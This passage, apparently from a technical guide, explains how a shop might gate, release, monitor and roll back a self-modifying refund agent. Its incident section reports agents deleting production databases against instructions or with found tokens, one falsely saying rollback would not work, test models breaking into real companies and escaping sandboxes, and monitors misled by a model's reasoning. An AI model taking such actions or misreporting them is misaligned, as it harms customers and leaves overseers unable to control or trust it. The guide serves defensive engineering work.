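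Averaging two measures of service quality is defensible, but including security in the average is much riskier. Suppose the shop gives accuracy a weight of 80% and resistance to attacks a weight of 20%. A candidate raises accuracy from 78% to 82%, but attacks now succeed 10% of the time instead of 1%. The weighted total still rises from 82.2 to 83.6, so the shop would promote the less secure agent.

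### A worked comparison

Suppose the shop has collected 400 fresh held-out complaints. The incumbent gets 312 right and the candidate 328. Both versions answered the same complaints, so the shop can count how often they differed:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 298 | 14 | 312 |
| Incumbent wrong | 30 | 58 | 88 |
| Total | 328 | 72 | 400 |

The candidate wins 30 complaints and loses 14, for a gain of 16 in 400, or 4 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this gain would typically vary from one sample of complaints to another, is:

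√(30 + 14 − (30 − 14)²/400) / 400 ≈ 1.65 percentage points

The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.8 to 7.2 points. If the shop had tested each version on a different set of 400 complaints, the same scores would have given an interval of about −1.5 to 9.5 points, and the shop couldn't have ruled out a loss. Pairing removes the chance that one version got easier complaints.

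The shop can also calculate how often luck alone would produce a result at least this good. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 44 disagreements would be like a coin toss. The usual approximation gives (30 − 14)/√44 ≈ 2.41, or a one-sided p-value of about 0.008. The exact coin-toss probability is 0.011. Either way, the result looks good for a single candidate.

The evidence for the change is much weaker if the optimiser tried 20 candidates on these complaints and this was the best. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates, which gives 0.16, so the gate should reject the change. The shop can avoid most of this penalty by choosing the best of the 20 on its validation set and testing only that one on the holdout.

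The shop may also want a minimum gain. Under Lonkar's rule, the interval's lower limit must exceed the smallest gain worth having. If the shop sets that at 1 point, this candidate fails even without the correction, because its lower limit is 0.8.

The staff should read the 14 losses too. *AgentDevel* (2026) bases its release decisions on such changes, counting pass-to-fail cases separately from fail-to-pass cases. If ten of the losses are the holdout's only complaints about injuries from broken glass, the candidate has lost an entire skill, and the overall gain hides it.

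For the safety condition, the shop has to assume the candidate is worse until the tests show that any drop is within its tolerance. Suppose it also tests 200 false claims. The reference version refuses 190 and the candidate 188, with four wins and six losses. That drop of 1 point could easily be luck, but the true drop could also be larger, and the shop can be 95% confident only that it is less than about 3.6 points. If the shop's tolerance is 2 points, the candidate fails.

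A gate that promotes whatever isn't clearly worse will let many bad changes through. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated two gates with 20 to 200 test cases. A simple gate that allowed an observed drop of up to 3 points promoted 29% to 42% of the candidates that had actually got worse, and a statistical gate promoted 22% to 35% of them. With 200 cases, the statistical gate's estimated probability of a regression averaged only 64% for these candidates.

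Lonkar measures safety against a fixed reference so that small losses can't add up from one version to the next. When the shop replaces the reference, it has to compare the new one with the old and count any loss it allows. With a tolerance of 2 points and two replacements that each allow a 1-point loss, a live version could be at most 4 points worse than the original, as long as the tests and complaints stay comparable.

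If a model judges the replies, the shop also has to subtract any bias in the candidate's favour. In a simulation without real agents, Lonkar tested a judge that overrated candidates by 25 points. A rule without a correction accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, while a rule that first checked the judge on separate cases accepted none.

### When the agent proposes changes every night

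The refund agent may keep proposing candidates for years, so the shop can't know how many to correct for. The shop may also want to stop a test early when the answer seems clear, but stopping early makes an ordinary p-value unreliable. A sequential test allows early stopping.

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, treats the comparison as a series of bets:

1. The test starts with a stake of 1.
2. Both versions answer the same complaint. If both are right or both are wrong, the stake stays the same.
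3. If only the candidate is right, the test multiplies the stake by 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, it multiplies the stake by 0.5.
4. The candidate passes as soon as the stake reaches 20. It fails if the complaints run out first.

If the versions are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average stake remains 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the shop checks (Ville's inequality). Eight wins in a row raise the stake to 1.5^8, or about 25.6, which is enough to pass 20.

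With 30 wins and 14 losses, the stake ends at about 11.7, so the candidate from the worked example would fail unless enough of its wins came early to take the stake past 20 along the way. Because the shop can stop the test at any time, the test requires somewhat stronger evidence.

ZayxShawn compared this sequential test with the common rule of keeping any change that raises the score. A separate language model proposed changes to the prompts of small models. Both methods used 40 questions to decide which changes to keep, and 120 other questions showed whether each change had really helped. When no real improvement was available, the sequential test accepted almost no changes. The common rule accepted 13 to 21 per run, of which 72% to 100% didn't help, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points.

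Its guarantee applies to each candidate separately. If the agent proposes a useless change on each of 90 nights, the shop should expect up to four or five to pass. One remedy is to give later candidates a smaller share of a fixed error budget. Lonkar makes each share inversely proportional to the square of the candidate's number. If the shop accepts a 5% chance of any false promotion and has only one measure to test, the first candidate gets about 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also gives each successive edit a smaller share, and it keeps the current version when the result is uncertain. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) addresses reuse of one benchmark by revealing only whether each candidate passed and dividing the error budget among all possible sequences of decisions.

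These budgets soon become very strict. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that do unacceptable harm. Its method, TRUST, relaxes the test as the number of accepted changes grows, and a language model assigns more of the budget to candidates that look promising. Across three benchmarks and two models, an average of 2.78% of the changes TRUST accepted made the agent worse, compared with 45.59% under the common rule. TRUST also ended with higher scores than the other statistical gates. Its guarantee assumes a limit on how much reusing validation cases inflates scores.

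Limiting the share of bad changes seems reasonable for most rewrites of the shop's replies, because a slightly worse apology does little damage before someone replaces it. It would be a poor rule for security, because a change that gives away customers' addresses is unacceptable even if nineteen others are harmless.

### What happened with two real gates

The only change the Infinity Machine wrote for itself was four short pieces of advice, such as running a one-minute trial before committing to a long search. The new version scored 0.944 on the development tasks, up from 0.927. Both versions scored the maximum of 1.000 on the held-out tasks, so those tasks could have revealed harm but not improvement.

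The test runs cost $5.50 for the new version and $2.72 for the old. This ratio of 2.02 exceeded the gate's limit of 1.5, so the gate rejected the change. Ganesan suggests that the advice led the agent to run more experiments. With only five test tasks, each run once, the gain of 0.017 was within the noise. The gate required no minimum gain, so without the cost limit it would have accepted a change that doubled the agent's costs for no demonstrated benefit.

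Shah and Kathrotia compared gated edits with ungated rewrites in the experiment that raised the number of bugs an agent solved from 2 to 16 out of 40. Each gated edit changed one module and had to pass on eight validation tasks and stay below a token limit. In the ungated version, the optimiser rewrote all four modules at once without validation.

| | Gated edits | Ungated rewrite |
|---|---|---|
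| Solved, same software project | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Solved, different project | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Solved, total | 16 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Tokens per task | 46,700 | 451,600 |
| Solved after transfer to a stronger model | 15 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

The gated agent solved about as many bugs with roughly a tenth of the tokens. The gate rejected one of the four edits, an increase in the agent's step limit from 12 to 18. That edit improved the development score but lowered the validation score and pushed token use over its limit. The ungated rewrite raised the step limit to 28 and kept the change.

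A difference of one bug in 40 is too small to show which method solves more, and a difference of three is weak evidence. The token difference is much more convincing, but the gate may not have caused all of it, because the gated optimiser also worked on smaller pieces of code and had 100 trial runs during the search, compared with 24 for the other. With eight validation tasks, a single lucky result moved the score by 12.5 points. The experiment supports a cost limit more strongly than the accuracy check.

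### Old scores and unsafe incumbents

A comparison with the current version can mislead if that version's score is out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, tested this with programs that needed permission to act. Language models repeatedly rewrote the programs to make them cheaper. A separate record showed what each program did, and a program that refused everything counted as a failure.

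Some programs saved money by remembering a permission and asking again only when its version number changed. They passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that made a permission also depend on another further up the chain. Someone could now withdraw the higher permission without changing the lower one's version number, and when that happened, the cheaper programs kept acting without authority. The original programs, which asked every time, still worked correctly.

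The shop could create the same problem by starting to sell through a marketplace. Suppose a rewritten tool wrapper caches an order's eligibility for a refund until the order record changes. If the marketplace can cancel refund rights in its own system without changing that record, the wrapper will keep treating the order as eligible. Last month's perfect test score would then be evidence about conditions that no longer apply.

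One experiment used parts of two published self-improvement systems, which keep an archive of versions and choose among them by score. After the rule changed, systems that reused the old scores kept an unsafe program in 22 of 48 histories. All 22 archives also contained a correct program, but the unsafe one ranked higher and was still in place after 100 edits. With updated scores, none of the 48 selected programs was unsafe on the original test suite, but the suite missed some faults. On new combinations of events, three programs were unsafe after 60 edits, compared with 25 under the old scores.

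All 22 failures occurred in programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, but the problem was not limited to that model. On another task, which used a real permission engine, relying on old scores kept unsafe programs in 12 of 24 histories, including some programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had edited.

A second experiment, with 72 separate histories, distinguished the version that the optimiser edits from the version that actually runs. The researchers varied whether each had to pass the current tests:

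| Check on the version being edited | Check on the version being run | Unsafe final versions, of 72 | Unsafe versions run after the change, of 432 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | Old scores | 22 | 132 |
| Current tests | Old scores | 22 | 132 |
| Old scores | Current tests | 0 | 0 |
| Current tests | Current tests | 0 | 0 |

Checking only the version being edited did not change which program ran. In 123 of the 132 unsafe cases, the optimiser had just proposed a program that passed the current tests, but the system ran an older program whose earlier score was higher. The shop could make the same mistake if it carefully tested each night's starting point but its live service kept loading the version with the highest recorded score.

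Current tests don't help either if the gate always responds to a failure by keeping the incumbent. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 unsafe programs to repair, allowing each model two proposals per program. In 14 of the 84 attempts, both proposals failed. In all 14, keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program running, while switching back to the original program restored safety. The gate had correctly rejected the candidates, but someone still had to decide what should run instead.

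The replacement also has to pass the current tests. In 20 of the 72 histories, the most recent version that had passed all the old tests was unsafe under the new rule. If no version passes, the agent should stop. In another 24 histories, a new requirement made every existing program fail, including the original. The optimiser found a repair after one round in 23 of them and after two rounds in the other, so a pause would have been short.

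If the live version fails the current checks, the shop's gate should therefore run an earlier version that passes them, or send complaints to the staff if there is none. It can separately choose which version the optimiser starts repairing. With three weaker models, editing the failed version left 14 of 42 programs unsafe after six rounds, while editing the original left one. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the starting point made almost no difference.

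These were small programs with exact rules and an original version that the researchers knew was correct. The shop may have no such version, and its judge can be wrong about a refund. The shop should still find it easy to adopt the main remedy, which is to record which rules and tests each score refers to and to repeat the tests whenever the rules or tests change. Jiang and colleagues use a similar method. When the company's service policy changes, their system builds a new set of simulated cases and scores both the candidate and the deployed version on it.

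### Releasing the candidate in stages

A candidate that passes the gate may still fail with real customers. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes four stages of release, which the shop could adapt like this:

| Stage | What the candidate does | What the shop can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Answers held-out complaints | Whether it meets the six conditions |
| Shadow running | Reads today's complaints, while the shop records its decisions without sending replies or paying refunds | How it handles current complaints and the real volume of work |
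| Small share | Answers one customer in ten, with 200 euros of the daily limit | How customers respond, and whether real payments work |
| Full release | Answers everyone | Rare and slow-moving problems |

Engineers call the small share a canary release, a term unrelated to the canary strings in test files. The shop should assign customers at random and keep each customer on the same version, so that a second email about the same parcel doesn't get a different answer.

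Shadow running is safe, but it can't show how a conversation would have continued under the candidate. If the candidate would have asked for a photo but the incumbent offered a refund, the customer replies to the offer. The shop can test longer conversations with simulated customers, as Jiang and colleagues do. In their simulation, a refund counts only if the simulated business system carried it out, whatever the agent told the customer.

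Jiang and colleagues run the new agent and GPT-5.4, the model it is meant to replace, with real customers at the same time. If the two ran at different times, a late delivery truck would make whichever was live that week look worse. They compare customer satisfaction and track how often each agent passes a case to a person. Their first version scored 4.6 points below GPT-5.4 on satisfaction, and the latest scored 1.7 points above it.

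*PEAR* (2026), which tests changes to search systems, allows three decisions at each stage. A candidate advances if the interval shows a gain and stops if it shows a loss. If the result is unclear, the candidate stays at its current stage while the team collects more data. To do this safely, the team has to plan the extra sampling in advance or use a sequential test.

A small shop will learn slowly. If it receives 1,000 complaints a month and sends one customer in ten to the new version, that version will handle about 100 of them. A fault that affects one complaint in 100 has only a 63% chance of appearing in that month. Using a small share of customers mainly limits how many a serious fault can reach, and provides little evidence that rare faults are absent.

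The candidate also has to stay unchanged throughout the trial. Lonkar warns that if it modifies itself, the version under observation is no longer the one that passed the tests. The nightly job can prepare the next candidate during the trial, but it shouldn't change the current one.

### Rollback and its limits

The shop should decide in advance what will end a trial. The trial should end at once if one customer's address appears in a reply to another, a payment goes to an unapproved account, or the log stops recording. Other events need a threshold, such as three refunds reversed in a day or a cost per complaint 50% above the current version's. If the staff check an ordinary 95% confidence interval every morning, they will eventually see a false alarm or a false success. Fixed limits and sequential tests avoid this.

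Someone must also have the authority to stop the trial without calling a meeting. For the most serious triggers, a program outside the agent can automatically switch back to the current version, provided that version still passes the current checks.

Restoring the previous prompt may not be enough to restore the agent's previous behavior. Lonkar's recovery package also includes the earlier tool versions, settings and traffic routing, along with a way to restore memory. If the candidate changed its customer notes from plain text to a table, the incumbent may be unable to read them, or may mistake a refused refund for an approved one. The shop can find such faults by letting a test copy of the candidate handle some complaints, switching back to the incumbent, and checking that it can finish the open cases. The incumbent also needs new authority to spend money once it is restored.

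Rollback changes what the agent does next, but it doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out. The shop can correct a wrong entry in its database and may be able to cancel a refund before the bank processes it, but it can't undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger. If the candidate promised 40 customers free replacements, those promises are still outstanding when the incumbent takes over again, and the shop has to decide whether to honour them. Actions that nobody can reverse need limits or approval before the trial begins.

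### When a strict gate refuses good changes

Strict gates block useful changes. In the worked example, a single test at the 5% level would detect a real gain of 4 points about 78% of the time and a real gain of 2 points about a third of the time. With the Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates, the chance of detecting the 4-point gain falls to about 35%, so the shop would reject most candidates that were really as good as the one in the example appeared to be.

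Wei and colleagues give an even stricter rule, which holds for any pattern of scores provided every round uses fresh, independent test cases. With 20 candidates and 400 complaints, a change must show a measured gain of more than 17 points to be accepted. To accept a measured gain of 4 points, the shop would need about 7,500 complaints. In the simulation with the biased judge, Lonkar's corrected rule accepted only 66% of the good changes with 5,000 cases for each test and another 5,000 for checking the judge. With 20,000 of each, it accepted them all.

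ZayxShawn also found that a stricter version of the sequential test, designed to control errors across many rounds, sometimes missed the one real improvement. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, found that validation helped when the new and old versions had been built or tested on unequal terms. Once the terms were equal, validation brought no detectable average benefit, and the strict gate had a measurable downside in one setting. The shop should therefore fix an unfair comparison before it raises the pass mark. But an intrusion detector doesn't write its own updates or learn to exploit the scoring, so the refund agent probably needs more protection.

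Safety checks can still allow large improvements. In the main study by Zhang and colleagues, programs were edited to reduce their running costs. When only some of the tests were used in the first three rounds, costs fell by 61%, but 95 of the 288 final programs were wrong. With full checks from the start, all 288 were correct and costs still fell by 43% on average. These savings don't account for the checks themselves, which used more resources than the edits saved when each version did only a little work.

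That is a problem for a shop that replaces its agent every night. Testing both versions on 400 complaints takes 800 runs, while the winner might answer only 33 customers before the next version arrives. Grouping a month's rewrites into one candidate would require fewer test runs and make the gain larger and easier to detect, though it would be harder to tell which rewrite caused a fault. The shop could also vary the rule by risk. A change to the wording of an apology might need only a small test, while a change to a payment tool would need the full gate.

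Refusing a useful change usually only delays it, because the shop can test it again on new complaints. With a security fix, though, attackers can keep using the weakness while the shop waits for proof that the fix improves accuracy. The shop could accept such a fix without any gain in accuracy, as long as it stops the known attack and meets the other five conditions. If even those checks take too long, the shop can switch off the vulnerable tool and have staff handle those refunds until the tests finish.

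## Incidents and monitoring: what deployed agents have done

Deployed agents have deleted customers' databases and shut down a server without finishing the safety checks. During security tests, AI models have also broken into companies that were not part of the test. The companies involved have publicly explained several of these incidents in enough detail to show which layer failed.

### Two deleted databases

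In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the agent reportedly deleted the live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. It then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data by hand (Fortune, 2025).

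Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible". It was possible because Replit's apps used one database for testing and live customer data, as SaaStr explains, and because the freeze was only an instruction. Replit soon announced separate databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database.

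In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, and the backups stored beside it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

In the hosting company Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to request the deletion. The token gave access to the customer's whole account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project. Railway's website would have given the customer 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API that the agent used had no such delay.

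Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes. It has an interest in how readers divide the blame, but it admits that its interface lacked the delay and that its setup process made the choice of token unclear. Abdelwahab claims that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's newer connection, because the connection offers only predefined tools. That claim is too strong, since an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use.

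The shop could copy the delay. If the payment service held each refund for an hour before sending it to the bank, staff would have time to cancel a mistaken one.

### A server shut down after three checks out of five

In the case described earlier, the logging service failed before Microsoft's operations agent had finished its safety checks. The agent had permission to shut down the virtual machine. Microsoft also had an approval policy, but the shutdown didn't go through it. Microsoft doesn't give a date or report any damage.

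Microsoft now asks, among other things, whether an action on an agent platform reliably stops being automatic when the evidence for it is missing, out of date or ambiguous. The shop can test this by disconnecting the test copy of its order database halfway through a refund. The refund should then wait for a person, even if the agent remembers a similar complaint that turned out to be genuine.

### Break-ins during security tests

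AI developers measure how well their models can hack by asking them to attack a made-up company on a closed network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt told Claude models that they had no internet access, but the environment, supplied by the testing company Irregular, was connected to the internet. Neither company noticed the connection, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026.

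In the most damaging case, the made-up company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data and, according to the September assessment, deleted records. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions.

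Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports a similar break-in by a Meta model. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports three such break-ins by Google's Gemini in May. Irregular said the Meta and Google cases involved the same problem as Anthropic's. The eight incidents (four from Anthropic, one from Meta and three from Google) are therefore closer to one recurring isolation failure than to eight independent ones.

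Other break-ins had different causes. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment and get into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

All these models had orders to attack something, and Anthropic's ran without the security safeguards of its released products, so the shop can't use their behaviour to predict what a refund agent will do. But the shop could make the same mistake as the testers. If an engineer connects the nightly job to the live payment service instead of the mock one, the agent may send real refunds while testing a new wrapper. The nightly isolation test should reveal this error.

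Several of these agents also misbehaved after they got stuck. Microsoft's agent had lost its logging service, and two of Anthropic's models couldn't reach the made-up target. Anthropic admits that before these incidents it had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The shop should test the agent with some complaints it can't settle with its permitted tools, and check that it passes them to the staff.

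| Incident | Layer that failed | Control that would have applied | Did the agent modify itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Action policy: the freeze was only an instruction | Separate databases, with no access to the live one from the agent's sessions | Not reported |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Isolation and action policy: the agent could read a powerful token, and deletion was immediate | A token for one task, stored out of reach, and a delay on every route to deletion | Not reported |
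| Microsoft, undated | Action policy: the agent's route bypassed approval | A program that blocks the shutdown until all five checks have passed | No, but it relied on a saved memory |
| Anthropic, four incidents, 2026 | Isolation and monitoring | A network probe before each test, and live monitoring | Not reported |
| Meta and Google, 2026 | Isolation | The same network probe | Not reported |

None of these accounts describes an agent that rewrote its own instructions, tools or code. Microsoft's case comes closest, because something the agent stored during one job affected a later one. The incidents are good evidence for limiting an agent's actions, credentials and network access, but they provide almost no evidence on whether hidden tests or a promotion gate would stop a harmful rewrite. The evidence on that still comes from experiments.

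*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a smaller incident that resembles a bad rewrite. A user had told an email assistant to propose deletions but not carry them out. When the assistant shortened its own record of the conversation, that instruction dropped out, and it went on to delete over 200 messages. The refund agent's nightly job could drop a limit in the same way while tidying a skill file.

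### What incident reports can't show

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* lists 199 incidents. In 72 of them, an agent caused harm in real use. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products, 28 came from developers' own tests, and 10 were attack campaigns against agents. Researchers mostly demonstrated prompt injection, while the harm in real use came mostly from the agents' own decisions, such as acting on the wrong files or going beyond the task. A red team that tests only for hostile instructions would miss much of that harm.

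Other collections have different totals because they count different things. *The Agent Incident Registry* has 487 records from 2022 to 2026 and separates actual harm from demonstrations. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public databases. These databases depend on media reports, so they are probably more likely to include a deleted database than a hundred customers who each wrongly lost a 20-euro refund.

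These totals can't be converted into failure rates, because nobody knows how many runs ended safely. Anthropic's July review, a rare exception, found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate covers hacking exercises in which a model might have had internet access, so it can't be used to estimate how often customer service agents fail.

Companies also choose what to disclose and when. Irregular said it had notified the affected AI developers by late July. Google confirmed its three incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. In a letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal disclosure requirements for tests of the most advanced models. Until such rules exist, a lack of published incidents is weak evidence that a product is safe.

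The first explanation of an incident may also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It said it should have been more careful about inferring a model's beliefs from what the model wrote.

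The July report had also described its newest model's behaviour as somewhat reassuring, because the model stopped once it identified its target as real. But the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same test. A single incident shows only one of the things a model might have done, so the shop shouldn't base a safety claim on one good outcome.

Even the extent of the damage can be unclear. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident database, lists "significant data loss", but Railway says the customer has all its data back. The entry may have been accurate before the recovery. Anyone who cites an incident in a safety case should record the date of the account and check later for corrections.

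### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the technical and safety features of 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. Developers had published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself for only four of the 30, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. They were much more open about what their products could do.

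The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries. The AI Agent Index reports that 23% had responded by publication, and that companies made substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some developers may therefore have good evidence that they haven't published. The index covers the makers of well-known products, so the shop can't use it to learn how much evidence other shops have before they put an agent into production. Because 24 of the 30 agents were new or had major updates in 2024 or 2025, the entries will go out of date quickly.

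The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies that develop the underlying models on how much they disclose. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Companies scored low on disclosing what happens after a model's release, among other areas. Customers who get less of this information from a supplier have to learn more from their own tests and monitoring.

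### Tying each action to a version

A trace is a record of the steps in one run. Microsoft's list of questions for agent platforms includes whether the records show who asked for each important action, what it did and affected, what data it carried, what evidence supported it, and whose authority the agent used. A self-modifying agent's trace also needs to identify the exact version and the learned material that the agent loaded. For the cracked mug, the shop's record might look like this:

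| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Email 4471, from the customer who placed order 1182 |
| Action and target | Refund of 30 euros to the original card |
| Data sent | Order number, amount and payment reference |
| Evidence | Order lookup at 9:15, and the customer's photo |
| Authority | A single-use handle, under the 50-euro rule |
| Version | Model version, and a fingerprint of the prompts, skills and tool wrappers |
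| Learned material | Paragraph 4 of the damaged-goods skill, written on 3 March from conversation 871 |
| Result | The payment service's receipt number |

The trace can point to the email and photo without copying them, so the log doesn't become another store of personal data. The shop needs to keep each trace at least as long as any descendant of the version it records is still running.

The agent must not control its own log, so other systems can keep the records in storage that the agent can't write to. The payment service can record payments, the order database can record lookups, and the program that starts the agent can record the agent's version. Every morning, a program can compare the payments with the traces. If there are 21 payments and 20 traces, either the log has a gap or someone has found a way to make payments that the log doesn't cover.

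The agent also needs its own account. Railway's system treated the agent's deletion request like any other request with a valid token. If the refund agent used an employee's login, the payment log would list all the agent's mistakes under that employee's name.

Accurate records of network access would also help with investigations. Anthropic's July review relied on an AI-assisted search to find the runs that might have reached the internet, and it missed some, including the one involved in the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A small team can review every trace, but a large service would need a first filter like this one that takes little compute.

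### Alerts, and actions that are too fast for them

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so no employee could have responded to an alert in time. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic says real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The shop should block or delay actions that are fast and hard to undo, and use alerts for damage that builds up over hours.

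The refund agent might trigger an alert when it has spent half the day's budget by ten in the morning. A jump in refused actions should trigger one too. If the payment service normally refuses two requests a day and refuses 15 on the morning after a rewrite, the limit is working, but the new version has probably learned something wrong. A single attempt to contact an unapproved address or change the log is serious enough for the shop to suspend the agent. Each alert has to go to someone on duty.

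A language model used as a monitor can look for problems that no fixed rule describes. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught its past incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them too. Anthropic ran these checks on incidents it already knew about, so the monitors may do worse on new kinds of failure.

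The shop's monitor should therefore examine the actions and receipts before it reads the agent's explanation. If the agent writes that it checked an order, the order database should have a record of the lookup.

### Finding everything that came from a bad change

Suppose the staff discover on Friday that the agent has refunded 12 customers without looking up their orders. Restoring an older version stops the immediate problem, but the shop also has to find out what else the agent learned from the same source. It could proceed like this:

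1. The staff pause the nightly job, save copies of the logs and files, and take over refunds until an earlier version passes the current checks.
2. They work backwards from the 12 refunds. Every trace shows the same paragraph in the damaged-goods skill, and its record of origin leads to a scammer's email from Tuesday.
3. They work forwards from that email. A search finds a stored memory that cites it and a rewritten tool wrapper that makes the order lookup optional. The ledger lists every version created since Tuesday night.
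4. They revoke those versions and reread every case in which the agent loaded any of the affected material. These may include honest customers whom the agent wrongly refused, as well as people it wrongly paid.
5. They rebuild from the last clean version and put any useful later changes through the promotion gate again. The scammer's email joins the attacks that the shop replays before each release.

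The search in the third step can miss affected files, because the nightly job may read the bad paragraph and write a similar rule elsewhere without citing it. The customer's credential that Microsoft's agent saved, for example, also spread to its sub-agents and investigation notes. A list of affected files based on recorded sources is therefore only a minimum. A list of every version descended from Tuesday night's is much longer and includes many harmless changes. The shop should use the longer list to decide which versions to revoke, and the shorter one to decide which customers' cases to reread first.

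The shop can rehearse this before a real incident. In an isolated copy of the system, an employee plants a harmless but recognisable rule, such as ending every reply about mugs with "cheerio", and lets the nightly job run for a week. A colleague who doesn't know where the rule started then tries to find its source and everything derived from it. If the colleague removes every file they found and the agent still writes "cheerio", the records of origin are incomplete.

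## Ownership: who approves release and accepts the remaining risk

After the 12 unchecked refunds, someone at the shop has to decide when the agent can be turned back on, and someone has to take responsibility for the money and for any honest customers the agent turned away. Dykstra points out that an organisation can question or discipline a colleague who approves a change, but when an agent approves one, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility to someone.

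### Who does what

The owner is responsible for the agent. At the shop, the owner is the head of customer service, who decides what the agent is for, pays for its mistakes from the department's budget, and accepts or refuses the remaining risk. The release approver decides whether a new version may go live. The testers run the holdout tests, isolation probes and attacks, and report directly to the approver. The engineer who maintains the nightly job can explain a change but can't approve it. Outside suppliers are responsible for what they promise in their contracts, such as a fixed model version, but not for how the shop uses it.

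The head of customer service would make a poor approver because a better agent cuts the department's costs and raises its satisfaction scores, which gives its head a reason to read an unclear result as a good one. The head of finance has less reason to do that. The approver can block a release but can't accept the risk on the owner's behalf, so both have to sign.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades is the audit's overall grade. For control, a self-review gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, and a separate organisation that the audited company pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the audited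 company appoints and pays it.

The head of finance would get a 1 for control if both heads report to the same director. The whole audit gets a 0 if the evidence is the agent's own account of its work. A 1 is probably enough for 50-euro refunds. For systems that could do more damage, Lee and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers build the safety case and a government body or accredited third party checks it.

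The approver also needs grounds for refusing a version that performs well. Suppose a candidate passes the promotion gate, but the testers notice that it sometimes tells customers it has checked an order when it hasn't. The shop should state in advance that such false statements rule out a release. Otherwise, the owner could argue that the candidate met every condition.

### The ownership and scope record

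The shop can put the main decisions on one page, which both the owner and the approver sign:

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Release approver | Head of finance; the operations manager when finance is away |
| Testers | An engineer from the payments team, and an outside specialist for attacks |
| Suppliers | The model supplier, with a fixed version and 30 days' notice of changes; the payment company |
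| Purpose | Complaints from the shop's own customers, in the languages it has tested |
| Tools and data | Order lookup, refunds and email replies, using only the orders of the customer who wrote |
| Authority caps | 50 euros a case without approval, and 2,000 euros a day |
| The agent may change | Prompts, skill files and tool wrappers |
| The agent may not change | Caps, grader, test complaints, promotion gate, isolation probes and logs |
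| Accepted risk | Wrong refunds of up to 2,000 euros a day, and up to 1% of valid claims wrongly refused |
| Risk not accepted | Showing one customer's data to another |
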